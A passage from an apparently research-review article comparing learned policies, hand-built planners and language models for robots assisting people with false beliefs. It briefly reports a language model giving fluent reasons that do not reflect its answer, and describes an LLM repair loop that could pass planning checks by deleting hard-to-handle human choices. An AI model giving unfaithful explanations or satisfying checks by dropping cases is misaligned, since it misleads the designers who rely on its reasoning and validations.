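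Neither version made a premature handover, so the study can't show how people react to one. It showed that people can finish a radio with a robot that uses a learned policy, but it didn't test whether they would do better with one that uses a hand-built planner.

The policy's main limitation in handling false beliefs is its lack of memory. It acts on what its cameras currently show, which Xu and colleagues assume is enough to identify what the person needs. That assumption fails in the pasta example because the kitchen looks the same whether the cook watched the salt go in or walked back a moment later. The policy would have to treat the two cooks alike. Xu and colleagues suggest adding memory in future work, which would at least give the policy the information it needs to tell them apart.

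### What the designer gives up

The 2023 planner's soundness guarantee holds only if the person behaves as the hand-written model predicts, but neither replacement has even a conditional guarantee. Designers instead have a success rate from tests, which applies only to people and rooms like those tested.

Learning from demonstrations saves labour, but less than it first appears. The radio demonstrations lasted 5.5 minutes on average, so 100 of them take about nine hours to record, with two people present throughout. When Xu and colleagues tried smaller sets, 20 demonstrations were enough for the robot to handle parts without errors, but reliable handovers took up to 60. The part of the job that involves a person also takes the most work when someone writes task networks, but recording a demonstration takes much less expertise than writing a method with preconditions.

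The three approaches also fail in different ways. If the designer of a hand-written model forgets that the cook might salt the water first, the planner makes the same mistake every time, and someone reading the policy can find the missing branch before the robot moves. A language model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. It often fails by doing nothing, which is easy to mistake for deliberately staying out of the person's way. A learned policy can also make physical errors, such as bumping the person's hand.

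The planner's clearest advantage over a language model is that people can inspect its reasoning. Its belief tables show on which turn the cook's belief about the salt became false. A language model can also give reasons, but they aren't always the ones behind its answer. In one of de Haan's tests, Jake fills a box with toys and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without step-by-step reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes and explained why. When asked "Why?", it reversed its answer and gave an equally fluent explanation for the new one.

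Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, examined the internals of a mid-sized open model and found components that track whether a belief still matches reality. The same components respond to a photograph that no longer matches the scene, so they seem to detect outdated representations in general. A designer who monitored them might learn that something was out of date without learning whether it was the cook's belief.

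*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) traces much of the dispute over machine theory of mind to disagreement about whether models should match people's behaviour or the computations behind it. A robot needs only correct predictions, but its designer also needs to know when they will fail, and the computation is relevant to that.

### Letting a language model write the task model

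A compromise is to have a language model write the planning problem and a conventional planner solve it. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which the model translates a description in ordinary language into PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. A validator then checks the syntax and a planner looks for a solution. If either fails, the system turns the error log into instructions for a local repair, and repeats this until the problem passes or the attempts run out.

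*PDDL-ART* (2026) does something similar for robot manipulation, starting from a demonstration. It also checks whether the resulting plan fits the intended task but, according to the paper, it is hard to verify without an expert that the PDDL and the demonstration describe the same thing. Juneja and colleagues had a related problem when they used a language model to write their benchmark tasks. Without the trial run in which every agent knew everything, 51% of the tasks were physically impossible.

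*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses the language model as the planner instead. A person and a robot build something together, each with a private goal. The model receives an explicit estimate of the person's goal and a record that includes a verifier's feedback on earlier steps. It then picks the next subgoal, writes a rationale and proposes an action. A designer can read the estimate and the rationale, but the same caution about stated reasons applies.

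For HATP/EHDA, the language model would have to write a second task network, for the person, and the planner is a poor test of whether that network is accurate. Suppose the first draft lets the cook leave the kitchen for good, and the planner can't find a policy that covers this. The easiest repair is to delete that option. The problem then passes every check, because removing a choice from the person leaves the robot with one less branch to handle. Solvability tests can catch a robot action with an impossible precondition, but a model of the person is more likely to pass them if it leaves out choices that are hard to plan for. To find these omissions, someone would have to compare the network with recordings of real cooks and look for steps it doesn't allow.
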